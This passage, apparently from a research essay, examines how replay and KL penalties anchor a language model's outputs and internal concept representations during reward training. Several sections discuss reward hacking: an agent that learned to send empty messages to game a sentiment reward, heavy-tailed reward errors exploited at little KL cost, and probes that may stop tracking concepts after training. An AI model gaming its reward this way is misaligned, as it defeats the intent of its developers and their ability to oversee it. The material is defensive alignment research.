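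They then fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama models and used public text to approximate Llama's unreleased training data. Replay raised accuracy on web navigation by up to 4.5 percent and on questions in Basque by 2 percent. So an anchor need not reduce performance on the new task, at least when examples of that task are scarce. However, *The Finetuner's Fallacy* found that a model exposed to domain data early in training kept its advantage at every replay setting.

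Some of the benefit may come from steadier training. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) trained tiny models of 6 million parameters on English and then on Spanish, stopping each stage at the same loss. A high learning rate in the second stage made the models forget more English, but with replay they forgot little even at a high rate. OpenAI saw a similar effect in reward training. Without the text term, every run on its two smaller models diverged above a certain learning rate, and runs with the term were less sensitive to the rate.

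### What the replayed text protects

All of these results measure loss or test scores. To understand a concept representation, we need to know which uses of the concept the text loss supports, and two bias tests in Ouyang and colleagues' appendix show this unusually clearly.

In one of them, Winogender, the model assigns a probability to a sentence such as "The mechanic called to inform the customer that he had completed the repair" and to the same sentence with "she" in place of "he". The researchers converted the two probabilities into an entropy, which is 1 bit if they are equal and lower if the model favors one version. On plain sentences, the largest GPT-3 scored 0.735. Reward training alone lowered this to 0.618, while reward training with replay gave 0.737. For all three model sizes on both tests, the entropy with replay was within about 0.01 of GPT-3's.

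The team repeated the tests with an instruction before the sentences, asking for a polite, respectful and unbiased completion. The entropy of the models trained with replay stayed at least 0.1 bits below GPT-3's in all six comparisons, and in two of them it was further from GPT-3's than the entropy of the models trained without replay. Lower entropy counts as more bias here, so the models trained with replay scored as more biased than GPT-3 despite the instruction.

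The simplest explanation is that a network can distinguish web text from an instruction, and a loss on web text constrains only the network's behavior on web text. A probe for truth could fail for the same reason. If a researcher fits and tests the probe on plain sentences, it may work perfectly after reward training with replay, even though the network's representation of truth has shifted in conversations, where the reward was applied. This resembles the model described earlier, which uses its truth bit in one setting and ignores it in the other. The bias tests measured only outputs, so they make this outcome plausible but don't show that any representation moved.

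Replay can also preserve things a developer wanted to change. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the largest GPT-3 gave true and informative answers to 25 percent of the questions, compared with 75 percent for PPO and 69 percent for PPO-ptx. In the smallest model, replay undid most of the gain: GPT-3 scored 19 percent, PPO 52 percent and PPO-ptx 29 percent. Web text repeats many misconceptions, and a model must keep predicting them to predict that text well, so replay would anchor a representation of truth that includes popular errors.

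Coverage also matters within a body of text. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that replayed old biographies while models trained on new material, using either one biography for every person or two for each person in half the group. The amount of replayed text was about the same, but the models forgot noticeably less when everyone was included. The paper also finds that replay shifts the convergence point of training toward the old knowledge. An anchor needs this kind of effect if it is to hold, but replay provides it only for knowledge the replayed text contains.

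Some concepts matter mainly in situations that reward training creates. A coding model may come to represent whether a unit test really checks the behavior a user asked for. That distinction constantly affects its reward but seldom helps predict the next word of a web page, so training on ordinary text would do little to keep the representation from changing. Pretraining text does even less to preserve abilities that first appear during reward training, because it can't restore a skill the model learned after pretraining. *Agentic-OPD* (2026) cites earlier measurements in which models trained for mathematical reasoning, by supervision or by reward, lost between 6.4 and 56.1 percent on a score for abilities they had shown partway through training.

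A developer could add transcripts of such situations to the replay set. But next-token training on a transcript also teaches the model to imitate the behavior in it, so the transcripts would have to show good behavior, and each would limit what reward training could change. Interleaving this kind of data is also a defense against misalignment, and in that use the limit is partly intended.

### Prediction as the reward

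Reinforcement pre-training differs from replay in that prediction is itself the rewarded task. The model reads the beginning of a passage, writes out its reasoning and guesses the next token, and it receives a reward if the guess matches the passage. There is no second loss to keep the model near its earlier state. If the developer later trains the model on a different reward, nothing from this method remains in the objective to counteract the new reward.

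Rewarding correct guesses also differs from minimizing a prediction loss. If the model guesses without written reasoning and has probability p of choosing the right token, the expected reward is p and its gradient is p ∇log p. Replay uses ∇log p without the factor p, so when the right token has a probability of 1 percent, the reward gradient is a hundred times weaker. The two objectives also have different optima. If "cup" comes next 60 percent of the time and "glass" 40 percent, the prediction loss is lowest when the model gives them those probabilities. Guesses drawn from that model are right 52 percent of the time, while a model that always guesses "cup" is right 60 percent of the time and earns more reward.

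In the four-token world of Ravfogel and colleagues, the truth direction helped by setting the model's confidence in the last token. Under a reward for correct guesses, the model can always guess the correct attribute. That guess is right if the first statement was true, and if it was false, the last token is random and no other guess would do better. Tracking the truth of the first statement therefore reduces prediction loss by up to 1 bit but earns no extra reward. Real text is less regular, and a model that reasons in writing might well consider how reliable a passage is, but the reward would support a concept of reliability only where it changes the best guess.

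## Penalizing divergence from the base model's predictions

Replay pulls a model toward whatever predicts the replayed text best, while a KL penalty pulls it toward the base model's own predictions.

### What the penalty measures

For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes, the KL divergence is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_y P(y) log( P(y) / Q(y) )

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose the base model gives "cup" and "glass" 50 percent each as the next word, and reward training moves them to 90 and 10 percent. The divergence of the trained model from the base model is then

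0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) = 0.37 nats

Swapping P and Q gives 0.51 nats, so the order matters. The usual penalty puts the trained model first, which makes it an average over the trained model's outputs. This order is called reverse KL, and the other is called forward KL. If the trained model gave "glass" zero probability, the reverse KL would be only log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the forward KL would be infinite.

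If a model always gives a response that had probability p in the base model, its reverse KL from the base model is log(1/p) nats, or 13.8 nats for a one-in-a-million response. The usual penalty is therefore large when a model picks up habits that were very rare in the base model, and fairly small when it loses habits that it had.

### Where reward and penalty balance

For a given prompt, training maximizes

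J(π) = Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the trained model, π₀ the reference model, r(y) the reward and β the strength of the penalty. To find the maximum, define

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into J leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

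The first term doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so J is highest when π equals π*. Lambert calls π* the "reward-tilted reference".

Here is the result for a prompt with three possible answers:

| Answer | Reward | Base model | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 70% | 56% | 0.06% |
| B | 0.5 | 25% | 33% | 3.3% |
| C | 1 | 5% | 11% | 96.7% |
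| KL from the base model | | 0 | 0.05 nats | 2.8 nats |

With β = 1, the model still mostly gives the worst answer. With β = 0.1, it almost always gives C. Always giving C would mean a divergence of 3.0 nats from the base model. An answer with zero probability in the base model would still have zero probability for any β.

A KL penalty with a fixed reference anchors the model's outputs because the optimal output distribution stays the same however long training lasts. With a small β, that distribution may still be far from the base model's. But if the reward comes from a probe on the model being trained, a change in the activations that raises the probe's score without changing the outputs adds nothing to the KL penalty.

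### Estimating it from the model's own samples

Summing over every possible response is infeasible, so developers estimate the divergence. They have the trained model write a response y, score its tokens under both models, and take the difference log π(y) − log π₀(y). This estimate, called K1, is right on average, but *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* points out that it is noisy and can be negative. In the two-word example, K1 is 0.59 when the model says "cup" and −1.61 when it says "glass".

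A popular alternative, K3, is π₀(y)/π(y) − 1 − log(π₀(y)/π(y)). It is never negative and usually less noisy. In the example, it is 0.14 for "cup" and 2.39 for "glass", and its average weighted by π is also 0.37.

Both estimates are correct on average, but training needs the gradient, and that depends on where the developer puts the estimate. The product rule splits the gradient of an average in the same way as it split the reward gradient earlier:

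∇E[k(y)] = E[k(y) ∇log π(y)] + E[∇k(y)]

Subtracting the estimate from the reward keeps only the first part, while adding it to the loss keeps only the second. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tried all four combinations by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics. The middle column shows each combination's average effect in the example, where the model outputs "cup" 90 percent of the time and the base model outputs it 50 percent of the time.

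| Estimate and placement | Push on the probability of "cup" | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Back toward 50%, with the correct strength | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | None | Unstable |
| K3 in the reward | Further from 50% | Collapsed |
| K3 in the loss | Back toward 50%, twice as strong | Stable |

With K1 in the loss, the average gradient is zero because probabilities always add up to 1, so the term adds noise without pulling the model toward the base model. With K3 in the reward, the penalty is 2.39 for "glass" and 0.14 for "cup". Training then makes "glass" even rarer, although the model already produces it less often than the base model does. This push away from the base model may explain the collapse.

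Putting K1 in the reward is the only combination of estimator and placement that gives the correct average gradient when the model trains on its own fresh samples. Shah and colleagues found that correct gradients also gave better results, both in mathematics and on college science questions outside the training data. K3 in the loss gives an incorrect average gradient, but it is common because GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares several responses to the same prompt, uses it. Readers therefore can't tell from β alone whether a run had a working anchor.

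### Chasing a target, and moving the reference

The right β depends on the scale of the reward, which varies between tasks. An early solution, from a 2019 paper that Lambert describes as the first to train language models on human feedback, was to choose a target divergence and let a controller adjust β. After each batch, the software computes

e = (KL − target)/target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

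and multiplies β by 1 + 0.1e. If the target is 10 nats and the measured divergence is 15, e is capped at 0.2 and β rises by 2 percent. If the divergence stays that high, β doubles in about 35 batches. Runs with different random seeds then end at about the same distance from the reference, which makes them easier to compare.

When the model's divergence from the base model is below the target, the controller also lowers β until the model has moved further, so training tends to use all the divergence the target allows. Most developers have since gone back to a small fixed β, or have dropped the penalty when the reward comes from a verifier.

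Resetting the reference removes the fixed optimum. By Ackermann and colleagues' rule, ten rounds at β = 1 end at the distribution for β = 0.1. In the three-answer example, this raises the probability of answer C from 5 to 97 percent. The final model is 2.8 nats from the original, but a developer who logs only the distance to the current reference would never see a value above 0.08 nats.

### Which text each anchor covers

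The KL penalty is computed only on the trained model's own responses, so it can cover less text as the model changes. Suppose the base model answers a fifth of the prompts in French, and reward training makes it answer everything in English. Dropping French adds only 0.22 nats to the KL divergence. Because the model no longer produces French responses, its predictions within French text can then change without increasing the penalty.

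Replay would protect those predictions if the replayed text included French. Replay also minimizes the forward KL. Lambert derives this for supervised fine-tuning, and the same algebra applies to any next-token loss on fixed text, so a model that gives almost no probability to a word in the replayed text incurs a very large loss. The KL penalty covers text that ordinary documents lack, such as a model's attempt to recover from a failed tool call, as long as the model keeps producing it and the base model gives sensible predictions for it.

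Using both anchors still leaves out conversations that resemble neither the training prompts nor the replayed documents. Average divergence can also hide large changes on a few prompts. If 1 percent of the prompts concern a delicate subject and the model's divergence on those is 5 nats, they add only 0.05 nats to the average. A concept that matters mainly on those prompts could lose its old role while the logged divergence stayed low.

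### Staying close without a penalty

Reward training often keeps a model fairly close to its starting point even when β is zero. In *RL's Razor*, reward training caused less forgetting than supervised training, even though the experiments used no KL penalty. The experiments trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

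A likely explanation is that a model trained on its own samples can only reinforce responses it already gives. In the three-answer example, suppose B and C are both correct and A is wrong. Sampling from the base model and keeping only the correct answers gives B 83 percent of the time and C 17 percent. Of the distributions that are always correct, this one is closest to the base model, with a reverse KL of 1.2 nats. A model trained by supervised learning to always answer C is equally accurate, but its reverse KL is 3.0 nats.

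*RL's Razor* proves that policy-gradient training with a pass-or-fail reward converges to the closest perfect solution. The proof assumes that each update fits the reweighted samples almost exactly, and that the set of distributions the model can represent has a shape that neural networks don't generally provide. Even ordinary gradient steps on three separate logits would break the result, because they would reinforce the more common answer B more than C, and B's lead would grow. The theorem gives a reason to expect training to favor nearby solutions, but it doesn't guarantee that a real model finds the nearest one.

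To study forgetting more closely, the researchers trained a small network to recognize pictures of digits and clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone. In this second stage they accepted any digit with the right parity, so "4" was a correct answer to a picture of an 8. Across about 500 runs per training method, the forward KL from the base model on the digit task predicted the loss of accuracy on clothing with an R² of 0.96 (a fitted curve accounted for 96 percent of the variation). Reverse KL did nearly as well, at 0.93, while measures of how far the weights or activations had moved had R² values between 0.34 and 0.58. The often-cited 0.96 comes from this small network; in the language models, the R² for forward KL was 0.71.

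The toy network also made it possible to calculate the nearest perfect solution. Supervised training on labels drawn from that solution caused even less forgetting than reward training did. So the final distribution seems to matter more than the algorithm that produced it.

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) examines which part of reward training prevents forgetting. The researchers trained Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge and an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown. On Countdown, supervised training on a larger model's answers raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 25 points but lowered its average on other tasks by 36 points. GRPO raised Countdown accuracy by 60 points with no loss on the other tasks.

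Removing the KL penalty (β = 0 instead of 0.05) made little difference to gains or losses, except when Llama models trained on instruction following. Models trained with REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient method, learned less than those trained with GRPO but also forgot little. Forgetting depended more on whether the model trained on its own recent output. Supervised training on correct answers from the initial model caused severe forgetting, but having the model generate new answers at the start of every pass through the data prevented much of it.

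Their explanation uses the two directions of KL: supervised training minimizes a forward KL, and reward training a reverse KL. Forward KL makes a model cover everything in its training data, so supervised training might be expected to preserve more of what the model knows, and it did in a simulation where the model was a single bell curve. When the model had two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task, supervised training took probability from the old curve to cover the new target. Reward training moved the new-task curve toward the target and left the old one nearly intact, but it also began to forget when the target was further away.

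Chen and colleagues also tested the link between KL and forgetting and found a correlation of only 0.52. Qwen 2.5 1.5B moved 35 nats during GRPO on Countdown and lost 0.9 points on other tasks. Supervised training on its own answers to general-knowledge questions moved it only 3 nats, but it lost 14 points. These results show that a developer can't choose a safe number of nats in advance. They don't directly contradict a law that compares methods on the same task, because the two runs used different tasks.

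The implicit effect also depends on the checkpoint where reward training starts. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025) followed models through supervised training and then reward training. Performance on tasks outside the training distribution peaked early in the supervised stage and then declined. Reward training restored much of the lost performance, but only when it started from a limited range of checkpoints, and it generally did not exceed the early peak.

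The penalty is still not redundant, because in the toy model, training on the model's own samples weakens the push but adds no spring. A pass-or-fail reward stops pushing once every answer passes, whereas a reward model usually keeps pushing because its score can go a little higher. The comparison between β = 0.05 and β = 0 also covered only two passes over 10,000 to 13,000 prompts, which may be too short for a weak spring to show any effect. Lambert shows one much longer run without a penalty, about a million responses from OLMo-2-7B, in which the divergence rose at first and then fluctuated.

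### How a small divergence can still allow bad behavior

A model can exploit errors in its reward even when the KL penalty works as designed. There are two theoretical explanations of how this can happen, and they hold under different conditions.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, start from the fact that a base model only predicts what people would do. A careful predictor can't rule out an action that people never take, especially in a situation its data never covered, so it gives the action a small probability. If the trained model takes the action with that same probability, its divergence from the people is infinite even though its divergence from the predictor is zero.

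Their theorem applies this to an idealized predictor that includes every computable hypothesis about how people behave, with a prior weight that halves for each extra bit in the hypothesis's program. Any hypothesis can be modified by adding a clause that says people start following a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward when some event E first happens. If the clause takes Δ bits, the new hypothesis has at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the old one. The two make identical predictions until E happens, so data from before E can't change their relative weights. When E happens, the predictor therefore still gives this policy a probability of roughly 2^−Δ. Switching to it permanently adds at most about Δ bits (0.69Δ nats) of KL divergence, however long the model follows it.

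More training data helps only when it includes simple events that had never happened before, and Cohen and colleagues prove that these run out extraordinarily slowly. This is a safety problem if maximal reward is harmful, the agent is capable enough to find the policy that earns it, and the agent's total KL allowance exceeds Δ. A tight enough limit on total KL would still keep the agent from switching to that policy. Real language models only loosely resemble the idealized predictor.

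The researchers looked for the same pattern in Mixtral-8x7B. Its base model wrote a student's lines in a chat, and an agent learned to write the teacher's. The agent's reward was the sentiment of the student's replies, scored from 0 to 1. An ordinary penalty on divergence was hard to tune because the agent either found a strategy whose reward outweighed the penalty or learned nothing. So they set a hard limit on the divergence over a whole 256-token episode.

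With 20 nats of KL divergence from the base model, the agent learned to send empty messages as the teacher. This led the student to send empty replies, which count as neutral and earn a reward of 0.5. Most of the divergence came from the first few turns. Once the transcript was a string of empty lines, the base model itself predicted more of them, so continuing added almost no divergence. With 10 nats, the agent did this part of the time. GPT-3.5 judged the untrained base model to be the better teacher in 89 percent of comparisons with the 20-nat agents and 85 percent with the 10-nat agents.

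A KL divergence of ten nats is enough for a model to always do something the base model would do once in 22,000 conversations. The silence was at least as frequent in longer chats, even though the same budget allowed less divergence per token. Developers should therefore track the total divergence over a response or conversation, because behavior can change completely even when the divergence per token is low.

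The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence is a simple behavior, but its simplicity does not come from being the best way to earn reward, so the claim that near-optimal policies have short descriptions remains untested. As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic reference that gives each action the lowest probability any plausible hypothesis assigns to it, and assigns the remaining probability to asking a person for help. A policy that stays close to this reference is guaranteed to stay at least as close to the people's behavior, provided the true description of that behavior is among the plausible hypotheses. Nobody has a practical way to compute this reference for a language model.

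The second argument, made by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, concerns the size of errors in the reward. They write the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the error. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance of a very large X falls off more slowly than any exponential. When it is, a model can earn a high average reward by almost always behaving normally and very rarely giving a response with an enormous error.

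In each row below, the model chooses responses with X above a threshold t just often enough to raise its average error by at least 10. Under the base model, X exceeds t with probability 1/t³ in the heavy-tailed case and e^−t in the light-tailed case.

| Threshold t | How often the model exceeds it | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 nats | 10 nats |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0024 nats | 10 nats |

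If the error in the reward is heavy-tailed, the KL penalty for exploiting it shrinks toward zero as the exploited errors get rarer and larger, so no value of β prevents the exploitation. If the true value V is light-tailed, the resulting policy has hardly more true value than the base model. When the error is light-tailed, the penalty stays the same as the errors get rarer and larger. If the error is also independent of V, and V has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the optimal policy's true value without limit.

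Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues expect it to fail in practice. They give a counterexample in which only mediocre responses receive noisy scores. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true value, yet choosing responses with ever higher scores brings the true value back down to a mediocre level.

Existing reward models don't appear to meet the condition for the catastrophe. The scores that Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 texts by a Llama model looked light-tailed. In a search for token sequences with unusually high scores, the best one scored about 1.9 above average. It was so improbable that producing it 1 percent of the time would raise the KL divergence by 13 nats and the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so worse ones may exist.

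The theorem also shows only that these policies exist, not that training will find them. A commenter on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL Penalty*, a blog version of the argument, objected that a model would have to sample the extreme responses to learn them, and that rewards large enough to matter would then be obvious outliers in the training logs. The post's author agreed and revised the post to say that detection could be "difficult" rather than "impossible", but still worried about future training methods in which a model learns from situations that no one can inspect.

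A bounded reward prevents this failure completely. Pass/fail unit test results and probe scores between 0 and 1 are bounded, but a probe's raw output, before it is squashed into that range, is not. Capping the reward doesn't address the first argument, however, because Cohen and colleagues' theorem already assumes rewards between 0 and 1.

Another option is to change the penalty. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL Penalty* suggests capping the ratio of any action's probability to its probability in the base model. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) replaces KL with the χ² divergence, Σ P²/Q − 1, which grows much faster when a rare response becomes common. In the heavy-tailed rows of the table, it is about 100,000 and 10 million, so the larger errors are now penalized more. This works as long as the error has finite variance, which is not true of some heavy-tailed distributions.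 In experiments across five environments, *Correlated Proxies* (2024) found that χ² often prevented reward hacking better than KL did. Penalizing changes in which situations an agent reaches also worked consistently better than penalizing changes in its individual actions, since a slightly different action can lead to situations the base policy would never reach.

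## Whether matching predictions keeps concept representations the same

A KL penalty keeps a model's predictions close to the base model's, but a probe reads activations. Relying on the probe therefore requires knowing how much matching predictions constrain the activations. For a network's last layer, a theorem shows that they do when the predictions match exactly, but it gives no guarantee when the predictions are only close.

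### What identical predictions guarantee

The final step of a language model is simple. The last layer turns the context x into a vector f(x), the embedding, and each token y in the vocabulary has its own vector g(y), the unembedding. The token's logit is the dot product of the two, so its probability is

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ_y′ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

A base model has vectors f and g, and a trained model has vectors f′ and g′ of the same dimension m. If the two models give every token the same probability in every context, then there is an invertible matrix A such that f(x) = A f′(x) for every x. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) starts from this theorem, which comes from earlier work.

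The proof is short. Comparing a token y with a reference token y₀ cancels the sum in the denominator and leaves

log p(y|x) − log p(y₀|x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀))

The trained model has the same left-hand side, so its right-hand side must match too. Choosing m tokens whose difference vectors g(y) − g(y₀) point in independent directions gives m equations, which is enough to solve for f(x). With these difference vectors as the columns of a matrix L, and the trained model's as the columns of L′,

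Lᵀ f(x) = L′ᵀ f′(x), so A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹ L′ᵀ

The matrix A depends only on the output vectors, so it is the same for every context.

The theorem needs a diversity condition that the context vectors span the whole representation space, and that the differences between token vectors do too. This is possible only if there are more tokens than dimensions. Language models meet this requirement easily. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions.

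By the theorem, if w was the concept's direction in the base model, then Aᵀw gives exactly the same scores in the trained model, so a new probe fitted on the trained model can recover the concept. A probe fitted on the base model may no longer work. Suppose the base model stores the truth of a sentence in one coordinate and its tense in another, and training swaps the two coordinates in both the embedding and the unembedding. No prediction changes, but the old truth probe now measures tense. If tense and truth are unrelated, its accuracy falls to 50 percent.

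Freezing the unembedding removes this freedom. Then L′ equals L, A is the identity matrix, and f′(x) equals f(x), so the old probe works exactly as before. Matching predictions in a single context are then enough to determine the embedding in that context, but the argument doesn't apply to contexts where the predictions differ.

### Predictions that converge while representations stay apart

In practice, the KL divergence between two models is small but never exactly zero. This matters because Nielsen and colleagues (2025) proved that, for any positive KL divergence, however small, two models can be at least that close and still have embeddings that are far from linearly related.

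Two small models illustrate this, each with four words and a two-dimensional last layer. In the first model, the unembedding vectors for "cat", "dog", "car" and "truck" point right, up, left and down, each with length ρ. Each context's embedding has length 1 and points in the same direction as the unembedding vector of the word that should come next. The second model is the same except that the unembedding vectors for "dog" and "car" are swapped, and so are the embeddings of their contexts.

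In the first model, a straight line separates animals from vehicles, because the cat and dog contexts lie to the upper right and the vehicle contexts to the lower left. In the second, the animal contexts lie at the right and left and the vehicle contexts at the top and bottom. No straight line classifies more than three of these four groups correctly, so even a newly trained linear probe fails, although the contexts are still neatly clustered by word.

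Both models predict the right word with the same confidence and differ only in how they divide the remaining probability. In a "cat" context, the first model makes "dog" more likely than "car", and the second does the reverse. As ρ grows, less and less probability remains to be divided:

| Length ρ | Probability of the right word | KL divergence | Squared logit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90.7% | 0.13 nats | 18 |
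| 6 | 99.5% | 0.015 nats | 72 |
| 12 | 99.999% | 0.00007 nats | 288 |

The embeddings are the same in every row. The last column is the sum of the squared differences between the two models' logits, and this sum rises as the KL divergence falls.

Nielsen and colleagues (2025) use the same construction with any number of labels and dimensions. They give all unembedding vectors the same length, place each context closest to the vector of its most likely label, and then permute the labels and move each cluster of contexts along with its label. They compare the embeddings using the mean canonical correlation. To compute it, they find the direction in each representation along which the two correlate most strongly, repeat this for the remaining directions, and average the correlations. A value of 1 means the representations are linear transformations of each other. In one series of models, lengthening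 the unembedding vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.8866 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation stayed around 0.001.

A corollary shows that if each input in a dataset has only one correct label, two models can both get arbitrarily close to zero prediction loss with embeddings that are not close to linearly related. So a low next-token loss, like a low KL divergence, does not guarantee similar embeddings, at least on text where the next token is nearly certain.

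These are existence proofs, and such cases may well not arise in trained networks. Nielsen and colleagues (2025) did find permuted clusters when they trained image classifiers with two-dimensional embeddings on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships in one network, but between the automobiles and the horses in another run of the same training. The test losses were almost equal, at 1.19 and 1.18, and the mean canonical correlation was 0.55. But the KL divergence between the two networks was about 1.1 nats, so their predictions differed, and the result doesn't show that real networks with nearly identical predictions have permuted clusters.

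Two dimensions are also very few compared with the thousands in language models. In a separate test on artificial data, the researchers varied the width of the hidden layers from 16 to 256 units. Wider networks learned more similar representations, and the results varied less between runs. This is encouraging for large models, though the tasks had at most 18 labels.

### Unlikely tokens carry much of the structure

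KL divergence weights each token's log-probability change by the token's probability, so even a large change to a very unlikely token adds very little to the divergence. Suppose one model gives a token a probability of one in a thousand, another gives it one in a million, and a second token has the remaining probability in each model. The log-probability of the rare token differs by 6.9, but the KL divergence of the first model from the second is only 0.006 nats.

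Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, propose a measure without this weighting. They center each model's logits so that they add up to zero in every context, and define

d² = E‖u(x) − u′(x)‖²

where u(x) and u′(x) are the two models' lists of logits and the average runs over contexts. A small logit distance d does guarantee that the embeddings are nearly linearly related.

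It also limits how much a fresh probe can lose. Suppose a linear probe on the base model's embedding gives the concept's probabilities exactly. Then some linear probe on the other model's embedding comes within a KL divergence of

½ ‖B‖² d²

of those probabilities. The matrix B contains the weights needed to build the probe's directions out of the tokens' unembedding vectors, and ‖B‖ is the most that B can stretch any vector.

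With d² = 0.1 and ‖B‖ = 1, a new probe can come within 0.05 nats of the old scores. With ‖B‖ = 10, the limit is 5 nats, which is useless for a yes-or-no concept because always answering "50 percent" is never off by more than 0.69 nats. If B is large, the probe reads a direction in which the unembedding vectors vary little, so the concept barely affects the logits. The guarantee is therefore weakest for coordinates that prediction hardly uses, the same kind that were hard to anchor in the toy model.

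A small logit distance always implies a small KL divergence, because d² is at least twice the KL divergence. In the other direction, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) need every token to have a probability of at least τ in both models. Then

d² ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) × KL

The factor grows quickly as τ shrinks. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ is at most 1/50,000. At that value the factor is about 23 million, so a KL divergence of 0.01 nats guarantees only that d² is below 230,000. If the least likely token has a probability of one in a billion, the factor is 1.7 trillion. A better proof could not help much, because it could remove at most the logarithm from the dependence on 1/τ.

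A developer could use the logit distance as an anchor in place of KL, but it has the opposite problem, because it would mostly penalize changes to tokens that are very unlikely to appear. Suppose training changes each of 50,000 logits by 0.1, half of them up and half down at random. This adds 500 to the squared distance and only about 0.005 nats to the KL divergence. Moving "cup" and "glass" from 50 percent each to 90 and 10 percent adds 0.37 nats to the KL divergence but only 2.4 to the squared distance. Nielsen and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that matching the logits of unlikely labels may teach a model noise if those logits have no meaningful structure.

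### What students keep of their teacher's concepts

To see whether the difference matters in training, the researchers used distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce a teacher network's output probabilities. Some students minimized the KL divergence from the teacher, and others minimized the squared logit distance or a version based on absolute differences. For each of three datasets, they trained five teachers and, for each teacher, five students of each kind.

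Synth is an artificial dataset with seven classes arranged in spirals, and the networks trained on it had two-dimensional embeddings. CIFAR-100 has photographs in 100 classes. SUB has 38,400 generated pictures of birds from 33 species, and each picture has one of 33 attributes changed, such as the color of the crest. The SUB teachers learned to recognize both species and attributes, but their students received only the teachers' probabilities for the species. The researchers then tested how well a new linear classifier could predict the changed attribute from a student's embedding.

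| Dataset and student loss | Label accuracy | KL from teacher | Mean canonical correlation | Attribute accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synth, KL | 99.9% | 0.046 | 0.580 | |
| Synth, squared logit distance | 99.9% | 0.002 | 0.999 | |
| CIFAR-100, KL | 48.0% | 1.29 | 0.515 | |
| CIFAR-100, squared logit distance | 49.3% | 1.32 | 0.763 | |
| SUB, KL | 92.9% | 0.65 | 0.42 | 5.5% |
| SUB, squared logit distance | 91.9% | 0.17 | 0.99 | 72.4% |

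Random guessing would identify the attribute 3 percent of the time (1 in 33), while the SUB teachers got 92 percent. The KL students therefore lost nearly all of the attribute information, though they became slightly better than their teachers at naming the species. Increasing their dimensions from two up to the teachers' ten hardly helped.

The likely reason is that the attribute mainly affected how the teacher ranked the species to which it gave low probability. A student trained to match all 33 logits has to reproduce that ranking, while one trained with a KL loss is barely penalized for getting it wrong. Reward training could have a similar effect on a concept that is easy to read from a language model but rarely changes which next token it rates most likely.

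On Synth and SUB, however, the students trained on KL ended up further from the teacher in KL than the students trained on logits did. Part of their disadvantage therefore came from fitting the teacher worse. The divergence of 0.65 nats on SUB is also far too large for the predictions to count as nearly identical. CIFAR-100 gives a fairer comparison because the KL divergences were about equal. The logit students' embeddings were still clearly more similar to the teacher's there, but neither kind of student matched the teacher's predictions well. Synth comes closest to the situation in the theorem, with a KL divergence of 0.046 nats and a correlation of 0.58.

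### A fine-tuned model starts from the base model

The students in these experiments had to learn their own representations, while reward training starts from the base model's weights and representations. On CIFAR-100, the students couldn't have inherited the teacher's weights, since the teacher was a ResNet-50 and the students were smaller ResNet-18s. On Synth and SUB, teachers and students had the same architecture, but Nielsen and colleagues (2026) describe separate random seeds for the students and don't describe copying any weights. The experiments therefore show how well matching predictions can align two representations that start out different. An anchor's task is easier because the two representations start out identical and only have to be kept together.

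The four-word model shows why the starting point could help. A word can be the most likely one in some context only if its unembedding vector is a corner of the polygon that all four vectors form. For "dog" and "car" to trade places gradually, at least one vector has to stop being a corner. The model can then no longer make that word clearly the most likely in any context, and a KL penalty would strongly penalize the change. So although the two arrangements give almost the same predictions, the path between them passes through much worse ones. This is a reason for some optimism but not a guarantee, because thousands of dimensions leave more room to go around such obstacles.

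Freezing the unembedding would rule out this swap, since the embedding of a "cat" context must stay closer to the "cat" vector than to the others. Smaller movements would still be possible. With ρ = 12, moving the embedding of a "cat" context half a unit toward "dog" adds only 0.012 nats to the loss.

Measurements of RLVR also suggest that models stay near their starting point. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, tried to predict a trained model's logits from the base model alone, using

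z(x) ≈ z₀(x) + ∇z₀(x)·(θ − θ₀)

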